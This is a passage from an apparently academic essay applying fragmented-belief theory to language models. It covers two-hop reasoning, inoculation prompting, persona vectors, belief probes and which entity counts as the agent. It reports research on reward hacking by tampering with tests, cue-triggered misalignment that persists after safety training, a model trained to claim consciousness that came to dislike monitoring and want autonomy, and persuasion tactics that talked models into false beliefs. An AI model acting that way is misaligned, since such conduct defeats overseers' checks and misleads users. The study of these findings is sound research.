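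On their account, a person starts a new fragment when she enters a new environment. When she first walks into a café called Bar Bert, for example, she starts a fragment with the café as its heading. Whatever she learns there goes into that fragment, even something unrelated to cafés, such as the meaning of "pusillanimous". Later she searches by heading, not by content. If a friend in a different café tells her a great deal about Bar Bert, that information goes under the other café's heading, so a mention of Bar Bert will normally bring back what she learned in Bar Bert, even if she learned more about it elsewhere. Headings don't have to be places. If she cares about warblers, she may copy what she hears about them into a fragment of their own.

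If a dog learns to respond to a bell in one room and then loses the response in another, the response can return when the dog is back in the first room. Psychologists call this *renewal*, and they have found it in almost every type of conditioning where they have looked for it, in people as well as animals. In rats, the old response came back even after 160 trials of unlearning. Renewal is part of the evidence that later learning doesn't simply overwrite earlier learning, because an overwritten response would not be there to return.

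However, a single store could also produce renewal if the animal had learned one consistent belief, that the bell means food in one room but not in another. Johnson and Seifert's 1994 study of a fictional warehouse fire is harder to explain this way because the cause of the fire didn't depend on where or when people answered questions about it.

Participants read thirteen messages about the fire, one at a time. The fifth said that the room where it started contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and the sixth retracted this. After ten minutes on another task, 90 per cent of the people who had seen the correction still referred to the paint or gas in their answers. One attributed the toxic fumes to "burning paint". On average, 4.9 out of ten inferences fitted the retracted story. More than 90 per cent of these people recalled the correction when asked, so they had not missed it.

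Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that people stored the paint and gas in a fragment about the causes of the fire and the correction in another, so they recalled only the first story when asked about causes. But someone who stored both messages together and failed to compare them might give the same answers. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people can use contradictory information than that they store it separately.

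### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

During training, a language model moves from one document to another, and each document has its own author. Andreas (2022) used a toy example in *Language Models as Agent Models* to explain what a network learns when those authors disagree.

Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements and B-type authors believe a different set. O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including any contradictions. One author writes each article, using only statements he believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict the text, without telling it who wrote each article. The network was an older type than those used in current chatbots.

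When the trained network wrote articles, 31 per cent were consistent with an A-type author and 33 per cent with a B-type author. The remaining 36 per cent could only have come from an O-type author. The network therefore contradicted itself from one article to the next, but nearly two thirds of its articles were consistent with A-type or B-type beliefs throughout.

This happens because the best way to predict the next statement is to work out who is writing. If a stands for a type of author,

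Pr(next statement | text so far) = Σ Pr(a | text so far) · Pr(next statement | a)

where the sum runs over the three types. Suppose, for illustration, that A-type and B-type authors each believe 100 statements and have none in common, so O-type authors believe all 200. Each author picks statements at random. An article that opens with five A-type statements can't be by a B-type author, and an A-type author is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as an O-type author to have written it. The probability that the next statement will also be A-type is then

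32/33 + (1/33 × 1/2) ≈ 0.98

although it was only 0.5 before the article began. The opening of the article acts as a trigger, and nobody had to plan it.

The network's internal state encoded the author's type. Andreas trained a simple classifier to predict the type from the state at the fifth token, and it was right for 98 per cent of new articles. When he started the network in the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89 per cent of the time.

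The encyclopedia broadly fits the inconsistency thesis, since conflicts occur more between contexts than within them. But Bendaña and Mandelbaum also expect a person to notice and remove a contradiction within a fragment, and nothing in the network does this. The network wrote O-type articles about as often as the other types because about a third of its training articles were O-type. A network trained only to predict text will be as consistent within a document as the people who wrote its training text were.

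Real authors tend to have beliefs that go together. Andreas points out that to continue a text whose writer claims that rutabagas are sentient, a model plausibly has to predict what else such a writer would believe, even though few people have ever written this. He also describes a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. But real models of the time were less reliable than the toy one. In a story by GPT-3, the narrator never ate grilled cheese before his mother died, but she always made it for him when he was a child.

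Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect a network trained on such a corpus, taken as a whole, to believe any of the statements, and that the beliefs exist only for the authors it is modelling in a given context. His example leaves out the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to answer as one helpful assistant. That stage in effect adds a very prominent author with fairly consistent opinions, so it might make the model's answers agree more often across contexts.

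### Facts learned apart

If isolation holds for language models, they should have trouble combining two facts they learned separately. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models facts about fictional couples. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. In the test, the models had to name the city where Russ's spouse was born.

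For 450 of the 693 sets of facts, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. The researchers tested the models on the other 243. All four models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, had learned the individual facts. They did well on the combined questions when they could first write out the linking fact, such as that Russ's spouse is Hay, but did no better than chance when they had to give the city straight away.

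Llama 3 8B did sometimes succeed when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. This comparison is the best evidence for isolation, because it changes only where the model encounters the facts. It isn't conclusive, though. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model that sees all three names in one document may learn to link Russ directly to Showing without combining the two facts.

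Isolation also isn't complete. In another experiment, Llama 3 8B learned invented facts connected to real ones, for example that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The researchers then asked questions that required both facts, such as who created her favourite language, where the model could know the real fact from its original training. It recalled more than 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, and answered about 20 per cent of the combined questions. This suggests that it knew both facts about 64 per cent of the time and combined them in a little under a third of those cases.

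Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause in small networks trained from scratch on symbolic facts. The training data included every individual fact, but only some of the facts appeared in questions that combined them. The networks learned to combine facts they had never seen together if the second fact had been the second step of another question in training. If the second fact had only appeared alone, the networks failed no matter how long they were trained.

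In the Russ and Hay example, the early layers correctly identified Russ's spouse as Hay. The later layers then needed to use this to find Hay's birthplace, but they had only learned to turn answers into output, because the early layers had always found the answer already during training on individual facts. Zhang and colleagues then built a network that passes its results through the same layers a second time, and it succeeded with every type of combination.

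The second pass gave the network no new facts, so the original failure came from how it processed the facts it had. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure that separate storage can't explain, because all the information was in the prompt. Each prompt gave three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question that required linking two of these sentences. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and trained on up to a trillion tokens, but none reliably beat the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. Llama 3 8B did better on Balesni and colleagues' questions when the facts were in the prompt, so not every model of that size has this problem. Still, a failure to combine two facts isn't enough to show that a model keeps them in separate fragments.

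The same networks provide some evidence for redundancy. Zhang and colleagues replaced the internal representation of the middle item in a question, the equivalent of Hay, with the representation of the same item from a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong, so the network in effect had a separate version of Hay for each fact that mentioned it. As these versions became interchangeable during training, the network got better at combining facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models trained to answer reversed questions still seemed to store each fact twice, once for each direction, so training doesn't always merge the copies.

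None of this sorts a model's facts into bodies of belief. Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace belong to the same subject and don't conflict, and the difficulty seems to affect any two facts the model learned separately. The difficulty resembles Jack's trouble with his neighbour's name more than Lewis's two pictures of Princeton. An access table could record it with one row for questions the model must answer at once and another for questions where it can reason in writing first.

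### Lessons that stay where the model learned them

Locality matters more for values, because developers train models in several settings and hope that good behaviour in one will carry over to the rest. A November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues suggests that it may not. The study examined *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in training through a trick, such as tampering with the tests that check its code, instead of doing the task. After a model had learned to reward hack and begun to misbehave more widely, safety training with chat-style prompts improved its behaviour in chats, but the misbehaviour persisted in agent tasks.

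Dubiński and colleagues cite this as an earlier case of the conditional misalignment they studied, and obtained a similar result with a simpler method. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 ordinary chat examples in which the assistant was helpful and harmless. The models could then pass the standard tests for misalignment but still give harmful answers when the prompt contained a cue from the coding data.

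This looks like renewal, because the models learned to misbehave while writing code and unlearned it in chat, and the misbehaviour came back when part of the prompt resembled the code. But the separation is only partial. Dubiński and colleagues note that remedies of this kind often reduce misbehaviour when the cue is present too, so the chat examples may have had some effect in the coding setting.

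*Inoculation prompting* uses the same tendency on purpose. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Normally a model learns both habits. The researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, then left it out when they tested the model on other subjects. The model answered in English, but still often in capitals. In another experiment, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Adding the instruction to only the Spanish half made the model reliably answer in French.

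Tan and colleagues attribute this to the instruction making the Spanish less surprising, which leaves training less to correct. If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, the training step raises that token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p. Suppose the model would start an answer in Spanish with probability 0.01 by default, but 0.95 after the instruction. The increase from a Spanish example is then proportional to 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, about a twentieth as much.

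Tan and colleagues' other tests support this. An instruction worked only if it described the habit in question, and similar wording alone was not enough. In another experiment, they taught a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the direct instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals, and they describe the method as inconsistent when it depends on such associations.

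Inoculation can also limit harmful behaviour. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost eliminated emergent misalignment from three datasets. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used the method in training its own models. But Tan and colleagues could still bring the behaviour back fairly easily with other instructions, and they suggest that a model may have learned to show the trait only when a suitable trigger is present. If so, the instruction has become a heading for the trait, somewhat as Bar Bert is for the meaning of "pusillanimous".

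*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) later examined how closely a new prompt must match that heading. Prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behaviour also put the model in an internal state closer to its state under the inoculation instruction. The similarity between these states predicted a prompt's effect better than the similarity between the texts alone. Retrieval in these models seems to depend on the degree of resemblance, so a prompt can partly match a heading.

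A prompt that resembles a trained cue can also trigger the associated behaviour even when it means the opposite. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that learned an invented token marking a "quarantine" environment where harmful behaviour was expected. Every related cue tested raised the rate of misbehaviour, which also occurred without the token. Even prompts that negated the original instruction often triggered it, though the strength of the effect varied widely between copies of the model.

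Negating the cue helps to distinguish a fragment from one consistent policy with an exception. An agent with a policy of misbehaving only in quarantine should behave well when someone tells it that it isn't in quarantine. A model that misbehaves anyway is responding to the presence of the cue rather than the meaning of the sentence, which is hard to reconcile with a single set of beliefs and values. But if many loosely related prompts can trigger the behaviour, and do so differently in different copies, then the fragment has no sharp boundary, and an access table has to record how often each prompt triggers the behaviour, not just whether it does.

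### Beliefs that ought to be hard to shake

Bendaña and Mandelbaum use multiple resistance to explain why people cling to flattering beliefs about themselves. They think most people will give up a belief about mathematics on the word of experts more readily than the belief that they are good or intelligent. For example, someone who goes through a painful initiation to join the Marines tends to like the Marines more as a result, since otherwise she would have to conclude that she had been an idiot. On their account, the belief that she is not an idiot has copies in many fragments, so evidence against it in one fragment leaves most copies unchanged.

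A language model's training text presumably states or assumes that the Earth is round far more often than it mentions any particular street in Princeton. If redundancy protected beliefs in models, the belief that the Earth is round should be among the hardest to talk a model out of. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to persuade models that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5.

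They offered no evidence for these claims. Some of their messages appealed to friendship or trust. Others criticised the model's style of arguing, used its earlier concessions against it, or argued that it had no real knowledge because it only repeated its training data. They counted a model as giving in if, in at least one of five runs, it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement.

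Every model gave in at some point. The eight available in October 2025 usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship or partnership were enough to persuade them. The eight available in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were often harder to persuade. Some rejected the emotional appeals and gave in only after the arguments about their training data and their way of arguing.

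Sokol and colleagues take this as evidence that these facts are not core beliefs for the models, at least under the conditions they tested. They didn't report how often each model gave in, so a model that failed once in five runs counts the same as one that failed every time. They didn't try the same messages on people, some of whom might also have given in. They also didn't test less central facts for comparison, so we can't tell whether the shape of the Earth has extra protection that wasn't strong enough.

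Some of the models may also have been playing along. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it described ships receding into the distance and the sun circling overhead like a lamp. This could be the start of a coherent set of false beliefs, or just a story to please the user. The prompts told the models to adopt the claim sincerely, but a model can follow that instruction without believing the claim. Asking it partway through the conversation to plan a long flight would better test whether its behaviour was guided by a flat Earth or a round one.

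The experiment also doesn't test the thesis directly, because multiple resistance concerns how hard it is to change stored beliefs, and a conversation doesn't change any of the copies in the weights. To test it directly, researchers would have to retrain models on false statements and compare how many examples it takes to reverse a fact that is very common in the training text with how many it takes to reverse a rare one. If multiple resistance is right, the common fact should need many more examples, in a wider range of contexts.

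The study does suggest one contrast with people. In the newer models, the model's view of itself often gave way first. A model would concede that its confidence was only a product of its training data, and the researchers then used this concession to undermine its belief about the Earth or arithmetic. In Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, people protect their opinion of their own competence before almost anything else. The model's concession may have been reasonable, since its confidence does depend on its training, but it was a mistake to infer from this that 2 + 2 might not be 4.

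### One set of weights

When someone learns a new word in Bar Bert, her fragments for other places stay as they were. But each step of training a language model changes weights that the model uses in every context, so training on one subject can alter what it does with another. The effects of narrow training often spread for this reason, as in emergent misalignment. This can happen even when the training content isn't harmful in itself. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to express odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the models also gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

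Even deliberate attempts to separate what a model learns can have side effects. When Tan and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against Spanish, it was also worse at learning to write in capitals, and they couldn't explain why. If a person's fragments are isolated, what she learns in one should not affect what she learns in another.

For a model to form a new fragment, the training data therefore usually has to contain a contrast as well as a new kind of context. Training GPT-4o on insecure code alone made it misbehave widely, but adding ordinary chat data confined most of the misbehaviour to prompts with a coding cue. The chat examples corrected harmful answers in conversation but not in contexts that looked like code. Inoculation can work without contrasting examples because the model already behaves differently with the instruction than without it.

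However, contrast can't be the whole explanation. Dubiński and colleagues found that on some individual questions, misaligned answers under the coding cue were most common at an intermediate share of insecure code and became less common as the share rose further, the kind of detail that no existing theory predicts.

Models ordinarily train on contrasting material, such as novels and legal briefs, and later on polite conversations and programming tasks that software scores automatically. Dubiński and colleagues argue that if harmful examples get into this mixture by accident, the rest of the data will dilute them and may leave behaviour that only certain cues bring out. They cite Murray and colleagues (2026), who traced some unintended behaviours of leading models to differences in format and style between parts of their training data. This is some evidence that division occurs outside the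 laboratory, though it doesn't establish that the divided parts are coherent enough to count as fragments.

Training can also work against fragmentation. Tan and colleagues suggest that models generalise broadly by default, perhaps because a broad change is the more stable solution. In Zhang and colleagues' networks, the separate versions of an item converged without being explicitly trained to. Weeber and colleagues' English manifestos changed models' opinions in four other languages, even though the language of a question is an obvious cue for keeping them separate.

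Models also differ from people in when fragments can form. According to Bendaña and Mandelbaum, people keep forming new fragments throughout their lives, whenever they visit a new place, but a model can acquire lasting fragments only while its weights are changing. Once the weights are fixed, an unfamiliar context can only bring out patterns of behaviour that they already allow.

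## What a fragment is in a network, and whose it is

An access table can describe a language model correctly without specifying what in the network produces each row. Elga and Rayo intend this, and don't expect each row to correspond to a part of the mind. They compare their tables with ordinary decision theory, in which someone can believe to degree one third that it will rain tomorrow without having a sentence about rain in her head labeled "1/3". On this neutral reading, a model has fragments if a reasonably short table predicts what it does, whatever its weights and activations look like.

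Bendaña and Mandelbaum defend an architectural reading for people, on which fragments are separate structures in memory. A table could then predict an agent's behavior well and still misdescribe the agent. Taken literally, this reading fits networks poorly, because a model's weights aren't divided into a part for chats and a part for agent tasks. But they identify a database partly by the access it allows, so they see little difference between two stores and one store with limited access. By that standard, a fragmented network needs a mechanism that makes some of what the weights encode available in one context and not in another, but it doesn't need separate stores.

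The architectural reading therefore predicts, unlike the neutral one, that researchers should be able to find such a mechanism in the activations and change many answers together by operating it, while the prompt stays the same. If they can't, the table may still summarise the model's behaviour well, but there would be no reason to think that the network contains anything like fragments.

### What a belief would look like inside

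Before looking for a mechanism that selects beliefs, researchers need some idea of what a belief looks like in a network. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for counting a representation as a belief. The usual tool for finding beliefs is a *probe*, a small separate program that researchers train to detect, from a model's activations alone, whether the model treats a statement as true.

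The first condition, accuracy, requires the probe's readings to be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the truth, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well. Coherence requires the readings to fit together logically and stay the same when a statement is reworded, so a model that believes Paris is in France should disbelieve that Paris is not in France. Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. The last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, someone leaving the house in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper,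 the model was probably using that representation.

Meeting one condition is not enough, as Herrmann and Levinstein found in earlier work. They tested probes that had scored over 80 per cent on common facts, and accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had detected a property other than truth that coincided with it in the original statements.

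The uniformity criterion seems to count against fragmentation. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model that tracked the truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. They also value coherence partly because it lets us understand a model as viewing the world in roughly one way. A model with two pictures of the world would apparently be neither uniform nor coherent.

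Uniformity and fragmentation conflict less than they seem to, because uniformity concerns how a network marks statements as true, while fragmentation concerns which statements it marks. Suppose that Lewis's brain marked everything he believed in the same way. On Nassau Street it would mark "the street runs east–west", and on the train it would mark "the street runs north–south". His beliefs would be uniform but still fragmented. Beliefs could also lack uniformity without being fragmented. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found that a model's activations seemed to mark truth differently for positive and negative statements about cities. That is weak evidence against uniformity, but it gives no reason to think that the model had two bodies of opinion about cities.

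A probe that correctly detects a false belief will look inaccurate, so a researcher who demands accuracy in every context may throw out the evidence for a fragment that contains false beliefs. If a model has fragments, the probe's readings should be coherent within each context but not across contexts.

### Moving a probe to a new context

The difference between marks and contents suggests a way to look for fragments. A researcher trains a probe on plain factual statements, then applies it in a different context, such as late in a long conversation. If the probe fails there, she trains a second one on uncontroversial facts in the new context and compares the two probes' readings on all other statements.

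| Original probe in the new context | Further evidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same readings as before | None needed | One set of beliefs |
| Still right about unrelated facts, but reversed on a group of related statements | The model acts on the reversed statements | A belief fragment |
| Still right about unrelated facts, but reversed on a group of related statements | The model doesn't act on them outside the conversation's story | Pretence |
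| Fails on everything | A new probe gives the old readings | One set of beliefs, marked in two ways |
| Fails on everything | A new probe gives different readings | A belief fragment with its own way of marking truth |

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a partial reversal. The researchers gave a Gemma model two conversations that it had not produced itself, both involving role-play or attempts to get around a model's restrictions, and measured how it represented answers to questions as the conversations went on. For general factual questions, the representations stayed roughly the same. For questions connected with the conversation, they inverted, so that the network came to represent factual answers as non-factual and vice versa. If the network had only changed how it marked truth, the general facts should have flipped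 too, so the contents must have changed.

This can still count as a fragment even though the general facts stay stable, because both of Lewis's fragments contained the belief that the street and the railway were parallel. But a model writing about a hollow Moon might show the same pattern. In plain factual text, true statements are also the ones the next speaker ought to affirm, so a probe trained on such text may be detecting either property, and only the condition of use can separate them.

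Some evidence suggests that pretence and deeper changes look different inside a network. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) cites a study by Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) in which models played historical figures such as Charles Darwin. Playing a role left the models' representations of truth largely intact, even when the performance was convincing. Emergent misalignment changed those representations more broadly. On this evidence, a misaligned model is a better candidate for having a second body of belief than a model playing Darwin.

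### Directions that change many answers

Probes for truth can detect what a fragment contains. *Persona vectors* are the best candidates for the mechanism that brings a fragment into use. They are directions in a network's activations that correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose work Beckmann and Butlin describe, found them by comparing a model's activations when it displayed a trait with its activations when it suppressed that trait.

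At a given layer of the network, the activations for a token form a long list of numbers, h. If v is a persona vector of length 1, researchers can *steer* the model by adding a multiple of v:

h′ = h + αv

The activations' score along v is h · v, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Steering raises that score by exactly α, because

h′ · v = h · v + α

and the prompt doesn't change at all. When the score along an "evil" direction is high, a model may say that it wishes for domination and would invite Hitler to dinner. Subtracting the same direction suppresses answers like these.

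This helps explain why training a model on insecure code changes its answers about dinner guests. The code contains no information about dinner guests, so Beckmann and Butlin argue that the model must already have been able to produce the harmful answers. They note that fine-tuning can have the effect of adding a constant vector αv to the activations on every input, which amounts to steering the model in every context. But some models misbehave only when they have to answer as a Python string. If the same direction v is responsible, training must have made α large when that cue is present and close to zero when it isn't.

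Beckmann and Butlin call persona vectors gateway features because each appears to control access to a large repertoire of responses already encoded in the weights. Steering works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones, as we'd expect if the direction helps select a response before the response is fixed. This account is very close to Bendaña and Mandelbaum's single store with limited access. Steering also meets one test for a fragment better than any prompt does, because a single change that the researcher controls alters answers on many subjects.

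*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) offers evidence against the idea that a persona only filters what the model expresses and leaves its underlying judgements constant. As Beckmann and Butlin describe its main result, one direction in the activations represents how much the model likes a task. For the default assistant, the reading along this direction is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model adopts an evil persona, the reading for phishing is high. The network thus represents both sets of preferences along the same direction. If the persona were only a filter, the direction should have kept tracking the assistant's preferences, unless those are represented somewhere else.

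The study also compared whole rankings of tasks, which research on drift from the assistant character has not done. It estimated how much the default assistant and six other personas, including a slacker, a contrarian and a mathematician, valued each of 6,000 tasks, based on their choices. Only the evil persona's scores ran opposite to those of several others, and the tasks each persona liked most and least fit its description. In an access table, each persona would have its own value function V.

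However, the researchers used prompts to create these personas, so the model may simply have been complying. The internal result makes this explanation less plausible, because the instruction seems to have affected how the network evaluated tasks as well as which ones it chose. But it doesn't rule out compliance, since a good actor may also work out what his character would enjoy.

A further problem is that a direction is a continuous scale, while an access table has separate rows. If a model can be anywhere between helpful and malicious, a theorist could divide the scale into two rows or two hundred. In Lu and colleagues' study of 275 roles, four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B, out of thousands in each model's activations. A few numbers therefore describe much of the difference between characters,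 but they don't determine where one character ends and another begins.

Beckmann and Butlin suggest that models tend to settle into a few stable regions of this space and are hard to move out of them. They propose three: the assistant, the evil persona, and a persona that claims to be conscious, which they call Aura. Models fine-tuned on bad medical advice and on extreme sports shifted in highly correlated directions, as if towards the same region. Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 600 short question-and-answer pairs in which it claimed to be conscious. The model also came to dislike monitoring and to want autonomy, though going by Beckmann and Butlin's account, the training pairs mentioned neither.

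If these regions have real boundaries, each could supply one row of an access table, and the architectural reading would be largely right about them. If characters shade into one another, the theorist chooses how to divide them into rows, and only the neutral reading remains. Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence partial. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, how close a reply was to the assistant character depended mostly on the user's latest message, so a model's position seems easier to change than it would be in a stable region.

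### The weights, the instance or the persona

Even if we fully understood the mechanism, we wouldn't know whether anyone is fragmented, because a fragment has to belong to an agent. When one set of weights produces both a kind persona and a cruel one, there may be a single agent with conflicting values or two agents who disagree.

The case for the weights is that they exist before a conversation begins and after it ends, hold every disposition that an access table records, and explain why separate instances usually resemble one another. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects this candidate. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), he argues that we interact with quasi-agents, which are virtual entities tied to the thread of a conversation. He ascribes quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires to them on the basis of behaviour, leaving open whether these are beliefs and desires in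 the full sense.

Beckmann and Butlin report three of his objections to identifying the agent with the model. The objections are that a model is an abstract function that might never run on a machine, that it doesn't change during a conversation, and that its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no coherent description fits it. The first objection fails if the proposed agent is a set of weights in use. The third, which Goldstein and Lederman (2025) also make, assumes that an agent must have a single set of beliefs and desires. Someone who thinks the weights are fragmented expects behaviour to vary between contexts, so the third objection succeeds only if no reasonably short access table can predict the variation.

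Hardware is a poor candidate because one machine may serve many conversations at once, and a single conversation may move between machines in different cities. The instance avoids both problems because it is the same run wherever the computation happens. Jonathan Birch (2025) objects that successive steps of that run have too little in common to form a lasting subject. He argues that only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect them, and that the impression of one speaker is an illusion.

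Beckmann and Butlin reply that the transcript leaves out most of the connection. A language model keeps a cache of intermediate results for every earlier token and draws on it when producing the next one, through a mechanism called attention. In Llama 3 70B, the calculation at the 101st token has

8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

separate links to the past, because there are 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers and 100 earlier positions. Some of these links carry something like a plan. When Claude had to continue a rhyme after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the model had written any of the next line. The word was not yet in the transcript, but it influenced what came next.

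This reply also leads Beckmann and Butlin to disagree with Chalmers about products that switch models partway through a conversation. The new model can't use the old one's cache and has to build its own from the text, so it may plan a different rhyme. Chalmers counts one individual throughout because the conversation continues, while Beckmann and Butlin count two because the switch replaces nearly all the first model's internal states.

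Personas are the third candidate, and Beckmann and Butlin distinguish two versions. On the *instance-persona view*, a mind is the part of a conversation during which one persona is active. On the *model-persona view*, it is the set of mechanisms in the weights that produce a persona, so Aura would be the same mind in every conversation where it appeared.

The main argument for both is that stable values seem to belong to personas. Two instances may behave very differently, and one instance may change character halfway through, but the helpful assistant remains recognisable from one conversation to the next. Goldstein and Lederman hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires predict its actions well enough, assuming it is rational, and Smolin and Wilder base their experiments on this definition. Goldstein and Lederman apply it to instances, which they say want to be helpful, honest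 and harmless and get further goals from the prompt. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this wouldn't predict Aura, which can appear when nobody has asked for it. A theory with a small number of personas would predict it, so it may identify the agents better by Goldstein and Lederman's own standard.

A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin shows how a persona lasts within a conversation. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had become Aura and left the text unchanged. They altered only the cached results for the model's own earlier replies, moving them towards the assistant character. When asked ten times who it was, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" before the change and a language model after it.

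The result, which Beckmann and Butlin call preliminary, suggests that a model's character depends partly on an internal record of how it has been behaving. The result doesn't favour the persona over the instance, though, because the record belongs to the instance. Another of their measurements is a problem for the instance-persona view. While the model reads a user's message, the direction that marks its own persona appears to represent the user instead. If a mind exists only while its persona is active, it would stop existing whenever the model read a user's message.

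There may also be no believer. On the role-play account, which Shanahan and colleagues developed in 2023, a model can produce a vast range of characters, none of which is its true self. A model that produces both a saint and a murderer needn't have conflicting values, just as a novelist who writes both doesn't. The characters have beliefs only in the sense that characters in a novel do. Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) draws on Wittgenstein's view that once we have described how people use a word in practical life, there is no deeper question about what it really means. If we apply that view here, we could describe when people find it useful to say that a chatbot believes something, and then stop asking who really holds the belief.

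The role-play account works best for a model that has only learned to predict text. Developers then train the model to favour one character, the assistant, which is therefore hardly one role among thousands. A model can also take on a character more or less deeply. Beckmann and Butlin cite an experiment by Berczi and Kim (2026) in which the assistant refused harmful requests while playing the villain Voldemort, but a model in which the researchers had induced the character more deeply did not. The assistant's values still governed its performance as Voldemort, but there was no sign of them in the second model, so it is harder to say that the second model was only acting.

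### One divided agent or several that disagree

The candidates lead to different verdicts on the same behaviour. Suppose that one persona ranks honesty above comfort and another ranks comfort above honesty.

| Who holds the values | The personas appear in separate conversations | One persona replaces the other during a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | One fragmented agent | One fragmented agent |
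| The instance | Two agents who disagree | One agent, either fragmented or changed |
| The persona within an instance | Two agents who disagree | Two agents, one after the other |
| The persona across instances | Two agents who disagree | The same two agents, taking turns |

If each persona is an agent, both agents are consistent and neither is fragmented. The choice of candidate affects whether there is any inconsistency to criticise, but not what the model will say next, which the same rows would predict in every case. One agent who ranks honesty above comfort in one setting and below it in another may owe us an explanation, but two people who disagree about honesty don't have to explain each other's opinions.

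Egan raises this problem for human beings in a note, where he asks how fragmented a person can be and still be a single thinking, acting subject. He imagines a body that one agent controls during the day and another at night, and says it is hard to locate the boundary between that case and an ordinary fragmented person.

Coherence can't be the only test of whether fragments belong to the same agent. If it were, no agent could have conflicting fragments, because any serious conflict would mean there were two agents. Lewis would have been one person on Nassau Street and another on the train. We think he was one person because he had one body and one set of memories, his two pictures of Princeton shared a great deal, and he changed his opinion as soon as the pictures came together.

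Defenders of the persona view can reply that the body matters for people but not for language models, which have no body that corresponds to a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin discuss Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", but most of us think he was the same man with a different character. That judgement may depend on his having the same body, and if so, we can learn little about models from it.

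Gage still remembered his life before the accident. Similarly, a new persona in a conversation still has access to everything in the cache, including intermediate results computed while the old persona was active. Beckmann and Butlin accept that this is a real problem for the instance-persona view, because it implies that a new mind can begin its existence already connected to another's. Instances in separate conversations share weights but have no such connection. Neither can use what the other has worked out, and a conflict between them never comes up inside either one.

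By the standards we apply to Lewis, then, the instance is the best candidate for a single agent that could be fragmented. Dubiński and colleagues' experiments with trained cues compared separate conversations, so the differences they found might only mean that the same weights can produce two kinds of agent. To show that an instance is fragmented, researchers would have to introduce the cue partway through a conversation, see the values change, then remove the cue and see them change back. But an instance is already fragmented if its values would change if the cue came next, even if it never comes, just as Lewis was fragmented whether or not he boarded the train.

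There is still a strong case for attributing fragments to the weights when the question is about the product rather than a particular conversation. A developer wants to know how the model will behave for millions of users, and an access table for the weights covers them all. For this purpose, whether the weights count as an agent matters less than whether the table is short and accurate.

The choice does matter when someone asks what "the model" values. Take the invented model that finds a software fault, and suppose that it has two personas. Both think the fault will cause harm with probability 0.6, and both count the trouble of reporting it as a loss of 1. One counts the harm as a loss of 5 and the other as a loss of 1. If each persona appears in half of all conversations, a survey of many instances would give an average loss of 3. An agent with that value would expect to lose

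0.6 × 3 = 1.8

by staying silent, so it would report the fault every time. In fact, the model would report it in only half of the conversations, because 0.6 × 5 is greater than 1 and 0.6 × 1 is not. The average describes neither persona, and it makes a wrong prediction about the weights.

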